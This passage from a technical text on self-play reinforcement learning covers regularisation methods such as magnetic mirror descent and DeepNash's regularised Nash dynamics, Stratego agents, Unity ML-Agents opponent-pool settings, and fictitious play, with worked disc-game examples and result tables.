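$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q_t(a)] - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

Here q(a) is the current score of action a, η is the step size, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The formula gives a policy that scores well while staying close to both the reference ρ (the "magnet") and the current policy.

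Sokota and colleagues prove that both players' policies converge to a single point if the step size η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's choices affect the other's scores. Each update divides the policies' distance from that point, in the paper's measure, by at least 1 + ηα. When α is zero, a basic version of the method cycles or diverges at any step size.

This is called last-iterate convergence because the latest policy itself approaches an equilibrium. Many older methods guarantee this only for the average of all the policies from training. To use that average, a researcher has to store many networks and pick one at random for each game, or train another network to imitate it.

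However, the penalty may make the policy settle somewhere other than the equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the penalty does no harm because the uniform reference is the equilibrium. But if rock's win over scissors counts 2 and the other wins still count 1, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time, and the penalty keeps the policy from reaching it.

| Penalty strength α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
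|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the equilibrium) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The first row shows the equilibrium, although learning without a penalty would not reach it. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a related algorithm: a stronger penalty allows faster convergence but can increase the remaining exploitability proportionally. Weakening the penalty as training goes on or moving the reference policy can avoid this trade-off.

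### DeepNash and the moving reference

DeepMind took the second route with DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that a player can arrange the pieces in about 10⁶⁶ ways. It describes training against past versions as a helpful trick that lacked theoretical foundations and was hard to tune.

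Their method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that each player pays for straying from a reference policy. The opponent receives the payment, which keeps the game zero-sum.
2. Train by self-play on the changed game until the policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new references and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so at equilibrium both choose heads half the time. Perolat and colleagues start from references that almost always choose heads, and they report the result of the first round. The later rows of the table follow from the same formulas.

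| | Matching player's chance of heads | Other player's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

The penalty makes each round converge, and in small games the policies that successive rounds settle on provably converge to an equilibrium of the original game. The penalty's strength never has to fall to zero, because as the reference approaches the equilibrium, staying close to it requires less and less deviation from equilibrium play.

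DeepNash won over 97% of its games against existing Stratego programs. On Gravon, a website for human players, it won 42 of 50 ranked games in April 2022 and reached third place. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it. The Gravon games hardly tested this, because the opponents did not know they faced a program and had no reason to look for its weaknesses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) adds that most strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

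### Does a pool help at all?

If a penalty can stop the cycling, ordinary learning algorithms with such a penalty might be enough. PPO already limits the size of each update, and researchers commonly add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. This has much the same effect as a penalty for straying from the uniform policy. Rudolph and colleagues argued that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned it properly. The settings that work in these games use more randomness than is usual in one-player problems.

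They tested this on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including Liar's Dice and versions of noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. Three of the seven algorithms they compared were general-purpose gradient methods (PPO, a close relative and magnetic mirror descent). The others included a method that trains against an average of past policies, one that builds a growing population of best responses, and regularised Nash dynamics. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings three times each, then ran the best five ten more times, for 7,000 runs in total. The general-purpose methods performed about equally well, and none of the specialised ones outperformed them. The population method did poorly in most games.

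This is stronger evidence than a set of match results, because exploitability accounts for every possible opponent. But Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games resemble one another. They tested one version of each specialised method, out of the dozens that exist, and stopped every run at 10 million steps, when exploitability still seemed to be falling. The winning method was also self-play with a carefully tuned push towards randomness, not naive self-play.

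### Ataraxos

Some of the same researchers then applied the approach to full Stratego. Their system, Ataraxos, trains on games between current or nearly current versions of itself and keeps no pool of old opponents. Training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, and both shrink over time so that the penalty dampens the cycles without holding back the final policy. The reference for moving pieces is a player that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it.

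Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the penalty too slowly left the agent's play underdeveloped. Weakening it too quickly brought rapid early gains, but the agent then lost its randomness and its ability to keep learning, and often became easy to exploit.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play, had time to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

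It was also cheap.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips for two to three months | 16 graphics processors for a week, and 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The match against Niemeijer was a better test of robustness than DeepNash's games on Gravon, since a top player had the time and incentive to find a weakness. Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, provided another such test. A version without search had beaten Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 more games against a version that searched before moving. By then he knew a good deal about how the system arranged its pieces, but he lost by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. He evidently didn't find a trick that worked every time, whereas the team that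 won ten games against OpenAI Five did. Still, a few people playing dozens of games can't explore much of Stratego, and nobody has computed the agent's exploitability.

### Successors in 2026

Straka and colleagues tested whether an agent needs a carefully built opponent pool to play a large game well. They used Generals.io, an online game in which two players expand armies across a mostly hidden grid and try to capture each other's general. Their agent trained for seven days on four GPUs, always against its current self, with an entropy bonus and a reward based only on winning or losing. Over two months on the public ladder, it won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Those two players still won about 28% of their games against it, and the ladder results don't show how it would fare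 against an opponent dedicated to finding its weaknesses.

An earlier agent for this game had less success training against its current self. Its builders reported that self-play with a reward only for winning or losing led to an overly aggressive and exploitable strategy. They added rewards for intermediate progress and trained several models against each other. The new agent used neither method, but it played far more training games because its simulator ran thousands of times faster. Whether an agent needs a pool of opponents may therefore depend partly on how much it can train.

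On the ladder, Straka and colleagues played a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand iterations, rather than the latest network. After the early stages, the average beat the latest network at every checkpoint they tested, typically by a margin that corresponds to winning about 59% of games. They suggest that the average retains behaviour against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. If so, averaging provides some of the benefit of an opponent pool within a single network, but they have not tested this explanation, and averaging may only smooth out noise.

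A running average can also serve as the reference policy. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) shows why a uniform reference can fail in games where most actions are useless. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to a square marked rock, paper or scissors, and it forfeited if it did not arrive in time. A strong penalty for departing from uniformly random steps made it forfeit most games. Once the penalty was weak enough for the agent to reach the squares, it was too weak to keep the agent mixing its moves, and the policy settled near a single move. A reference that trailed behind the agent's own policy avoided this, because it stopped pulling towards forfeits once the agent had learned to avoid them. The agent with this reference converged within 2 million steps, while one version with a uniform reference learned almost nothing for the first 7 million. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors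 with unequal payoffs, where no action is useless, the two kinds of reference did about equally well.

### What search adds

Chess and Go programs also manage with their latest model as the opponent, but unlike a policy network alone, they search before each move, looking ahead through possible continuations from the current position. Search can find a strong reply that the network would not have selected by itself, so the program can make up for some of the network's weaknesses during the game.

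Looking ahead is simpler in games like chess, where nothing is hidden. A position has the same value however the players reached it, so the program can pick the move that leads to the best one. In Stratego, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player would bluff with other pieces. Ataraxos therefore uses a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward from many of these guesses, and makes one more regularised update to its policy for that decision. This search raised its Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the version without search.

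When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the trained policy, the rating fell to 1733, far below that of the network without search. The network played both sides in the simulated continuations, so the search found moves that exploited the network's own quirks but failed against other opponents. Self-play training has the same weakness. Search in chess and Go also depends on the network to suggest moves and judge positions, so it can inherit the network's blind spots. AlphaZero solved fewer than 4% of the Penrose chess puzzles before it trained on such positions, and attackers have beaten strong Go programs that use search.

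### Where the guarantees stop

The convergence proofs apply to much simpler learners than the systems that won these matches. The proof for magnetic mirror descent assumes exact scores for every action and a separate set of probabilities for every situation. A neural network shares its weights among situations and learns from noisy samples, and *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the theory does not yet cover neural networks. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that, in games that unfold over several moves, a gradient method produces some policy during training that comes close to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, but this need not be the last policy.

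The most successful variants have even less theory behind them. With a fixed reference and a constant penalty, magnetic mirror descent provably converges, but usually to a policy that is still somewhat exploitable. Ataraxos weakens the penalty over time, and *EMAgnet* moves the reference. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports no known convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with either change. Regularised Nash dynamics has a convergence proof for a moving reference, but DeepNash only approximates each round with a neural network. Perolat and colleagues say that even estimating a best response to their agent during training would be computationally intractable in Stratego.

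A penalty also addresses cycling more directly than narrowing. It encourages an agent to try unusual actions one at a time, but an unfamiliar strategy may consist of thousands of coordinated actions. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times avoided fights and attacked buildings for whole games. An agent that occasionally takes a random step is very unlikely to find such a plan, so its copies may never have to learn to counter it.

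## Sampling opponents from a sliding window of snapshots

An opponent pool can bring back opponents that the agent no longer meets, which a penalty does not do even when it stops the latest policy from cycling. The simplest pool to maintain is a sliding window, which keeps a fixed number of recent snapshots and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. ML-Agents, the Unity toolkit behind the football and tennis demos described earlier, works this way. *Self-Play*, part of an online course by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, teaches the method with a two-a-side football game.

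### Unity's five settings

Unity's *Training Configuration File* describes five settings that control the pool. The table's last column gives their values for the two-a-side game after Unity's *Self play hyperparameter improvements*, a revision of the toolkit's example files.

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Football example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `save_steps` | Learner's steps between snapshots | 20,000 | 50,000 |
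| `window` | Number of snapshots in the pool | 10 | 10 |
| `play_against_latest_model_ratio` | Chance that the next opponent is the current policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `swap_steps` | Opponent's steps before another opponent replaces it | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| `team_change` | Learner's steps before the other team takes over the learning | 5 × `save_steps` | 200,000 |

Only one team learns at a time, while the other plays with frozen weights. When the frozen team is due for a swap, Unity's trainer loads the current policy with a probability set by the latest-model ratio. Otherwise, it picks one of the stored snapshots, all equally likely. Even the "latest" opponent is a copy that stays frozen until the next swap. The trainer stores the snapshots in a list with one slot for each snapshot in the window. With a window of ten, the eleventh snapshot overwrites the first and the twelfth overwrites the second,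 so each new snapshot replaces the oldest one.

The effect of `team_change` depends on the game. In two-a-side football, both teams share one network, so a team change only switches which side the learner plays on. In Unity's other football example, two strikers face a goalkeeper, and each role has its own network and its own window. The strikers learn for 200,000 steps while the goalkeeper's network stays fixed, then the roles reverse. Each turn adds four snapshots to the learner's pool, so a window of ten holds snapshots from about two and a half turns.

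A step is one decision by one player, so a team of two adds two steps to its count at each moment of play. Unity counts the frozen team's steps separately, as ghost steps, and measures `swap_steps` in them. While the two strikers learn for 200,000 steps, the lone goalkeeper takes 100,000 ghost steps, so swapping the goalkeeper four times requires an interval of 25,000. When the goalkeeper learns for 200,000 steps, the strikers take 400,000 ghost steps, so four swaps require an interval of 100,000.

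The length of the run and the interval between snapshots are both measured in the learner's count, so they can be compared without conversion, however many players are on the team.

### How far back the window reaches

In the common football configuration, training lasts up to 50 million steps, with a snapshot saved every 50,000. That makes about 1,000 snapshots, of which the pool holds ten at a time. The oldest snapshot in the pool is between 450,000 and 500,000 steps old, so the window reaches back about 1% of the full run.

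This share shrinks as training continues. After a million steps the window covers half of the training so far, but by the end it covers a hundredth. Suppose the agent stops using some attack after 10 million steps. By 10.5 million, no opponent in the pool uses the attack either, and the agent trains for another 39.5 million steps without having to defend against it. If the agent forgets how to defend against the attack, its results against the pool will not reveal this.

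The next table compares several configurations. The two longest come from files that users published on Hugging Face.

| Configuration | Steps between snapshots | Window | Planned length | Reach of the window | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity's default values | 20,000 | 10 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 40% |
| Common football configuration | 50,000 | 10 | 50 million | 500,000 | 1% |
| Same length, top of Unity's typical ranges | 100,000 | 30 | 50 million | 3 million | 6% |
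| First user's football run | 50,000 | 10 | 1 billion | 500,000 | 0.05% |
| Second user's football run | 200,000 | 50 | 1.2 billion | 10 million | 0.8% |

Unity's default values would let an agent train against fairly old snapshots, but the default run is very short. The first user made the run 20 times longer than in the common configuration and did not change the pool settings. The second user chose a window that reaches back 20 times as far, but it still covers less than 1% of the run.

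The agent doesn't play much against any one snapshot either. Half of its opponents come from the window, so each of the ten snapshots accounts for about 5% of play. A snapshot stays in the window for 500,000 steps and is the opponent for only about 25,000 of them. Once it leaves the window, the agent never plays against it again.

Unity changed `swap_steps` in its football example from 50,000 to 2,000. At the old setting, the program drew only about ten opponents while a snapshot was in the pool. Each draw had a 5% chance of picking that snapshot, so it had about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of leaving the pool without playing. The new setting gives about 250 draws, so each snapshot plays about a dozen times on average. Changing opponents more often makes learning less stable, but Unity also warns that an agent that faces one opponent for too long may overfit to it and then lose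 more often than expected to the next one.

Old snapshots can also be missing when a user wants to test the finished agent. The toolkit saves model files separately from the opponent pool. By default it keeps five, saved 500,000 steps apart, which cover only the last 5% of a 50-million-step run. The `even_checkpoints` option instead spreads the five files evenly over the run, one every 10 million steps, so the user can at least check whether the agent still beats much earlier versions of itself.

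### The disc game with a window

The disc game is a difficult case in which we can work out exactly whether a longer window would stop the cycling. An agent on the rim beats every other agent less than half a turn behind it, and training against only the latest agent returned to its starting point after four steps.

Now let each new agent be the best response to the average of the last W snapshots. An agent's average score against several opponents in this game equals its score against their average position, so the best response lies on the rim, a quarter turn clockwise from the direction of that average. Once the pool is full, training settles into steady steps of some angle θ. The snapshots in the window then lie θ, 2θ and so on up to Wθ behind the new agent, and the direction of their average is halfway along, at (W + 1)θ/2 behind it. This must equal a quarter turn:

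$$\frac{(W+1)\,\theta}{2} = 90^\circ \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \frac{180^\circ}{W+1}$$

A full lap of 360 degrees therefore takes 2(W + 1) snapshots.

| Window W | Step per snapshot | Snapshots per lap | New agent's average score against the window | New agent's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 60° | 6 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 5 | 30° | 12 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 16.4° | 22 | 0.70 | 1 |
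| 30 | 5.8° | 62 | 0.66 | 1 |

With a window of ten, the new agent beats all ten snapshots in the pool. It ties with the snapshot just before those, which lies exactly half a turn behind, and loses to the ten before that. The snapshot before those is at the same point as the new agent, and the pattern repeats. So the agent loses to nearly half of its past versions, but none of those are still in the pool, and testing only against the pool never reveals the losses.

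A longer window slows the cycle but doesn't end it. Keeping the whole window and picking a member at random for each game doesn't help either. The snapshots always cover a little less than half the circle, so their average stays well away from the equilibrium at the centre. The exploitability of that average equals the average score in the table, which never falls below about 0.64 however long the window is.

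Playing half the games against the latest model undoes most of the slowing. If the newest snapshot gets half the weight and the window of ten shares the other half equally, the steady step is about 86.5 degrees and a lap takes just over four snapshots, almost as if there were no window. The agent also loses to some of the snapshots still in its pool, because the newest one has so much more weight. A real learner would take much smaller steps than an exact best response, so these figures don't predict how fast a Unity agent would cycle, but they do show that the ratio and the window can't be judged separately.

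### Games shaped like spinning tops

The disc game is an unusually hard test because there is no overall strength to gain in it. In most games that people play, practice makes a player better against nearly everybody. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that such games have the spinning-top shape mentioned earlier. The top's height represents overall strength, and its width at each height represents how many styles beat one another in cycles at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom, since few strategies lose to everything, and wide in the middle, where players of similar strength have very different styles. It narrows again towards the tip, where strength matters more than style.

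The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this by letting players use their moves as a code. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its early moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Then 2ⁿ strategies can each have a unique ID number and a copy of the same table listing who should beat whom. When two strategies meet, they send each other their numbers, look up the result, and play the rest of the game to produce it. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one in which all the strategies form a single cycle.

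In noughts and crosses, n is 5.58, enough for 47 such strategies. In Go, each player can fill its own half of the board with 180 stones in any order, and the order alone can encode about 1,000 bits. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, far more than any pool could hold.

These strategies make no sense as Go play, because they ignore the position, signal which strategy they are, and then half of them lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play this way, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would find such a cycle. But it does rule out the possibility that ordinary board games contain only a few short cycles, which a modest pool could cover completely.

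### How large a pool would be enough?

A pool need not cover the whole game if its strongest strategies have a simple structure. If strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, cycles occur only within a layer. Each round, a new agent that beats every member of the pool replaces an old member.

The new agent must be in at least the same layer as the strongest pool member, because it beats that member. It could be another strategy from that layer, but this cannot continue forever. For example, if a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors played at equal skill, none of the three beats a pool that contains all three, so the next agent has to come from a higher layer.

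Czarnecki and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for pools of fixed size. If the pool's strongest member is already in the upper part, where the layers get narrower, training reaches the top as long as the pool is at least as large as that member's layer. If the whole pool is still below the widest layer, the pool must be at least as large as the widest layer. In a game with no cycles, each layer contains one strategy, so a pool of one is enough and plain self-play works.

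The guarantee suggests that a sliding window can work with a finite memory. It also suggests that an agent needs less variety in its opponents when it starts out strong, for example because it first learned from human games or searches before each move. A network that starts from random weights has to climb through the wide middle of the top, where a short window is most likely to fail.

However, there is no simple way to measure the widest layer without going through the entire game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. So the result explains why a window might be long enough, but a designer can't use it to choose the window's length.

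Czarnecki and colleagues also tested the idea on nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they created roughly 1,000 strategies by taking search programs of different strengths, varying their random choices, and adding programs that tried to lose. They then recorded the result of every pairing. For StarCraft, they used existing results from 900 AlphaStar agents.

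The simulated learner began with a pool of the weakest strategies. In each round, it replaced the oldest strategy in the pool with one that beat the pool on average. If several qualified, it chose the weakest, so it could not jump to the strongest strategies by luck.

Training with small pools cycled in every one of these games. Somewhat larger pools let it reach a higher level before it got stuck in cycles. Above a critical pool size, which differed between games, training converged on the strongest strategy in almost all of them. The exception was the disc game, where training kept cycling however large the pool became. In an artificial game governed entirely by ratings, a pool of one was enough for training to converge.

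The experiment supports the spinning-top account and, like a sliding window, always removes the oldest member. But the learner could only choose from lists of about 1,000 strategies, whereas Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of strategies for noughts and crosses alone at more than 10⁵⁶⁷. The critical sizes were measured on those lists and might be far larger in the full games. The StarCraft agents were also a skewed sample, because AlphaStar's training had already selected agents for beating earlier ones.

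### When ten snapshots count as one

A large pool of snapshots isn't necessarily varied. In the layered game, the pool had to contain every style at its current level. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a similar result for games without neat layers. The strategies used in a Nash equilibrium form the strongest group, those used in an equilibrium among the remaining strategies form the next, and so on. If a pool contains an entire group, any agent that beats every pool member must belong to a stronger group. Ten copies of the same style would meet this condition only if the group contained no other style.

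Neighbouring snapshots in a training run are often nearly identical. In Unity's example with the strikers and the goalkeeper, the program updates the network after every 20,480 steps of experience and saves a snapshot every 50,000 steps, so only two or three rounds of updates separate one snapshot from the next. The window of ten snapshots covers about 24 of the more than 2,400 rounds in the full run. The learning algorithm, PPO, also keeps the change in each round small.

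The disc game shows the effect of such small differences. Suppose training moves the agent by one degree between snapshots. A window of ten then covers snapshots from one to ten degrees behind the learner. Their average is 5.5 degrees behind, close to all of them, and the best response to it is still 84.5 degrees ahead of the learner. Training therefore continues around the circle just as it would against a single opponent. At this speed, the window would need 179 snapshots to limit the agent to one degree at a time.

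Saving less often spreads the same ten snapshots over a longer stretch of training. According to Unity, a larger `save_steps` therefore gives the agent opponents that vary more in skill and possibly in style. Unity adds that learning to beat more varied opponents is harder and may take longer. Its typical range for `save_steps` goes up to 100,000, but ten snapshots would have to be 5 million steps apart to span a run of 50 million.

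A window of very similar snapshots is still useful. Cohen gives two reasons for Unity's buffer of past policies: it varies the opponents, and it lets the learner face a fixed opponent for longer. Near-identical snapshots can serve the second purpose well. They change more slowly than the learner, which makes training steadier, but they offer hardly any protection against strategies from earlier in the run.

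Spreading the snapshots out doesn't help with habits the agent has had from the start, because all of its snapshots share them. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) observed this problem in simulated bodies that learned to wrestle, run and kick. After very long training, agents did well against particular kinds of opponent but failed against others, such as those from a run that started with different random weights. Win rates during training also rose and fell as each agent adapted to its opponent's latest changes.

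Bansal and colleagues trained three policies at once, each of which drew its opponents from the current and past versions of all three. They tested this in sumo, where a player wins by knocking the other over or pushing it out of the ring. With a humanoid body, the best of these policies did significantly better than the best of three trained separately. With a four-legged "ant" body, the two did about equally well. They suspect that the ants from different runs behaved too much alike for mixing them to help.

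### Choosing a stretch of history

A window of fixed length covers a smaller and smaller share of training. The alternative that Bansal and colleagues tested grows with the run. At training iteration v, the program picks an opponent at random from between iterations δv and v, with equal probability for each:

$$\text{opponent} \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\delta v,\; v)$$

If δ is 1, the opponent is always the latest version. If δ is 0.8, it comes from the last fifth of training so far, and if δ is 0, it can come from any point in training so far. Even when δ is 0.8, the pool covers a share of past training 20 times as large as the pool in Unity's common football configuration does at the end of its run.

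Bansal and colleagues had already found that training only against the opponent's latest version caused problems. In a race between two ants, one became more skilled early in training and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen old versions gave steadier results. To compare values of δ, they trained four sumo agents with each body and had them play each other. They held these matches at many points during training, always between agents with the same amount of experience, and averaged the results.

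| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of training (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Last half of training (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All of training (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version produced the fewest wins with both bodies. The humanoid did best when its opponents were drawn from the last half of training, and much worse when they were drawn from the whole history. For the ant, only drawing from the whole history made a clear difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the two bodies differ because of how they behave before training. An ant that moves at random in a small ring is still a fair opponent, but a humanoid that moves at random falls over within a few steps, so the learner learns almost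 nothing from playing the earliest humanoids.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that weak opponents give little signal. But there was only one agent for each setting and body, and Bansal and colleagues note that runs with different random starts often produced different behaviour, so some of the gaps in the table could be due to luck.

*Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) later found no general advantage in training against old opponents. It compared agents trained against the latest version of themselves, the best version so far, or a random past version. In the board game Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the agent trained with random past versions did worst, winning about 46% of its games against the agent trained with the latest version and 43% against the one trained with the best version. In a simulated sumo game,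 the three methods were almost exactly even.

These matches, like those in Bansal's table, were between the trained agents. They show which agent beats the others, but neither comparison tested how easily an unfamiliar opponent could exploit each agent. An agent that has practised against a wide range of old versions might lose these matches and still be harder for such an opponent to exploit.

### Keeping the strongest instead of the newest

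A limited pool can also drop its weakest member rather than its oldest. Creus Castanyer (2023), in *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game*, considered both rules for an agent that controls fleets of robots in a programming competition. The main version used a sliding window, picking the most recent snapshot half the time and a random other one the rest of the time, much like Unity's default. Creus Castanyer calls this prioritised fictitious self-play, although that name normally refers to methods that choose opponents by win rate.

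Creus Castanyer also ran some experiments that ranked the snapshots with TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo. The ranking could show whether the oldest snapshot was less skilled than the others before the program removed it. The main experiments did not use TrueSkill because the rating software would not scale across many parallel training jobs. A queue needs no ratings, which may be partly why dropping the oldest snapshot is so common.

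The poker agent *AlphaExploitem* uses a stricter rule from an earlier poker program, AlphaHoldem. Its main pool, called a K-best league, holds five snapshots. At regular intervals the current agent plays all five and replaces the lowest-rated one if its own Elo rating is higher. A strong snapshot can therefore stay in the pool for the whole run, and a weak one may never enter it.

Making this choice by rating is risky in a game with cycles. In the earlier made-up example, C had the lowest rating of three agents but could still beat A, which had the highest. If a pool had room for only two of them, a rule based on ratings would drop C, the one opponent that A still had to learn to beat. A would then win every game against the rest of the pool.

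*AlphaExploitem* makes up for this by adding two sources of opponents. One is a buffer of 25 past versions of the agent, which play styles it has since abandoned, including flawed ones. The other is a set of hand-written weak players with typical human faults, such as raising almost every time or folding whenever possible. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with a six-card deck, the resulting agent won about 1 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand from weak players, about twice as much as an agent trained only with the K-best league.

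Besides having trained against a wider pool, *AlphaExploitem* can look back at earlier hands against the same opponent, which the other agent cannot. When the researchers hid those hands from the trained agent, its winnings fell to 0.54 big blinds per hand, about the level of the agent trained in the league alone. The varied opponents apparently taught it to recognise and adjust to different styles more than they taught it a single strategy that does better against everybody.

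## Weighting the whole history of opponents

If a pool never drops a snapshot, an abandoned strategy can always come back as an opponent. But by the end of a long run the pool may hold a thousand snapshots, many of them weak or nearly identical, so the training program needs a rule for how often to draw each one.

### Fictitious play

The oldest rule gives every past opponent the same weight. In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, a way to solve a game by imagining that the same two players meet over and over. In each round, a player works out the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. If the opponent has played rock 60 times, paper 30 times and scissors 10 times, the player treats it as somebody who mixes the moves in those proportions, and answers with paper. In a symmetric game both sides can share one history, so the rule is

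$$\pi_{t+1} = \mathrm{BR}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\pi_k\right)$$

where BR stands for the best response.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. According to *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024), the averages also converge in potential games, a class that includes games in which all players want the same outcome. But in 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a non-zero-sum game, with three moves for each player, in which the averages never settle. The players cycle through their moves and stay with each one longer than the last by a roughly constant factor, so the latest stretch of play always outweighs much of what came before.

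In the disc game, the guarantee covers a player who picks one of the first t agents at random for each game. This player's exploitability is the distance from the centre to the agents' average position. Every agent is on the rim, so its position is an arrow of length 1 from the centre. Each new agent is the best response to the average of the earlier ones, which is the point on the rim at a right angle to the sum of their arrows. If that sum has length √t, adding the new arrow gives a length of √(t + 1), by Pythagoras. The first arrow has length 1, so the sum after t rounds has length exactly √t, and the average position is √t/t = 1/√t from the centre.

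| Rounds | Exploitability of the even mixture | Exploitability of the newest agent | Turn from the newest agent to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 30° |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1 | 11.5° |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.7° |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.6° |

The agents never stop cycling through their strategies. Successive cycles take about 17, 37, 56 and 76 rounds, but each makes up a smaller share of the history than the one before. This is why the average strategy can converge here but not in Shapley's game. Convergence is slow, since a tenfold drop in exploitability takes a hundred times as many rounds.

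The newest agent makes no progress by this measure. After 100 rounds it beats the average of its pool by only about 0.1, and it loses almost completely to the snapshots a quarter turn ahead of it. Because the pool still contains those snapshots, matches against individual members would reveal the weakness, which a sliding window would have hidden.

### The average and the latest

The guarantee in Robinson's theorem applies to the average of the policies over the whole training history, but people usually deploy only the latest network. The theorem doesn't cover that network, even if it was trained by fictitious play against opponents drawn uniformly from the full history. It also doesn't cover averaging the networks' weights, as the Generals.io agent does, because that is different from averaging their policies.

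When a game lasts many moves, an average of several policies must account for how often each one reaches a given situation. Suppose a poker player picks one of two saved policies by coin toss before each hand. The first policy reaches a certain betting situation in 90% of the hands it plays, and the second in 10%. When the player is in that situation, the first policy is in use 90% of the time, so a single policy that imitates the mixture must weight the two policies' moves 90% and 10% there, rather than equally. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver developed this version of fictitious play in 2015. It can use approximate best responses, which matters because a reinforcement learning algorithm rarely finds an exact one.

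Heinrich and Silver followed it in 2016 with neural fictitious self-play, which trains two networks. One uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response to the average of the past policies. The other learns to imitate that average from a stored sample of moves made by past best responses. The sample comes from actual play, so each situation appears in it about as often as the policies reached it, and no separate weighting is needed. The imitating network is the one to deploy. McAleer, Fox and colleagues point out in *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) that the stored sample may become prohibitively large in complex games.

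Equal weights also waste training. According to *A-PSRO*, fictitious play can be very slow in games with many strategies. One reason, given by Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, is that much of the training goes into beating poor policies.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which DeepMind introduced for its StarCraft agent AlphaStar, keeps the whole history and shifts the games towards more useful opponents. If the learner's current win rate against opponent B is x(B), the program draws B with probability

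$$P(B) = \frac{f(x(B))}{\sum_C f(x(C))}$$

where C runs over everybody in the pool. The function f decides what counts as useful. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* gives the two usual choices. One is (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that beat the learner, more strongly for larger p. The other is x(1 − x), which favours even matches and gives little weight to opponents that the learner nearly always beats or nearly always loses to.

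Take a pool of three opponents against whom the learner wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games.

| Weighting | Easy opponent (90%) | Even match (50%) | Hard opponent (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
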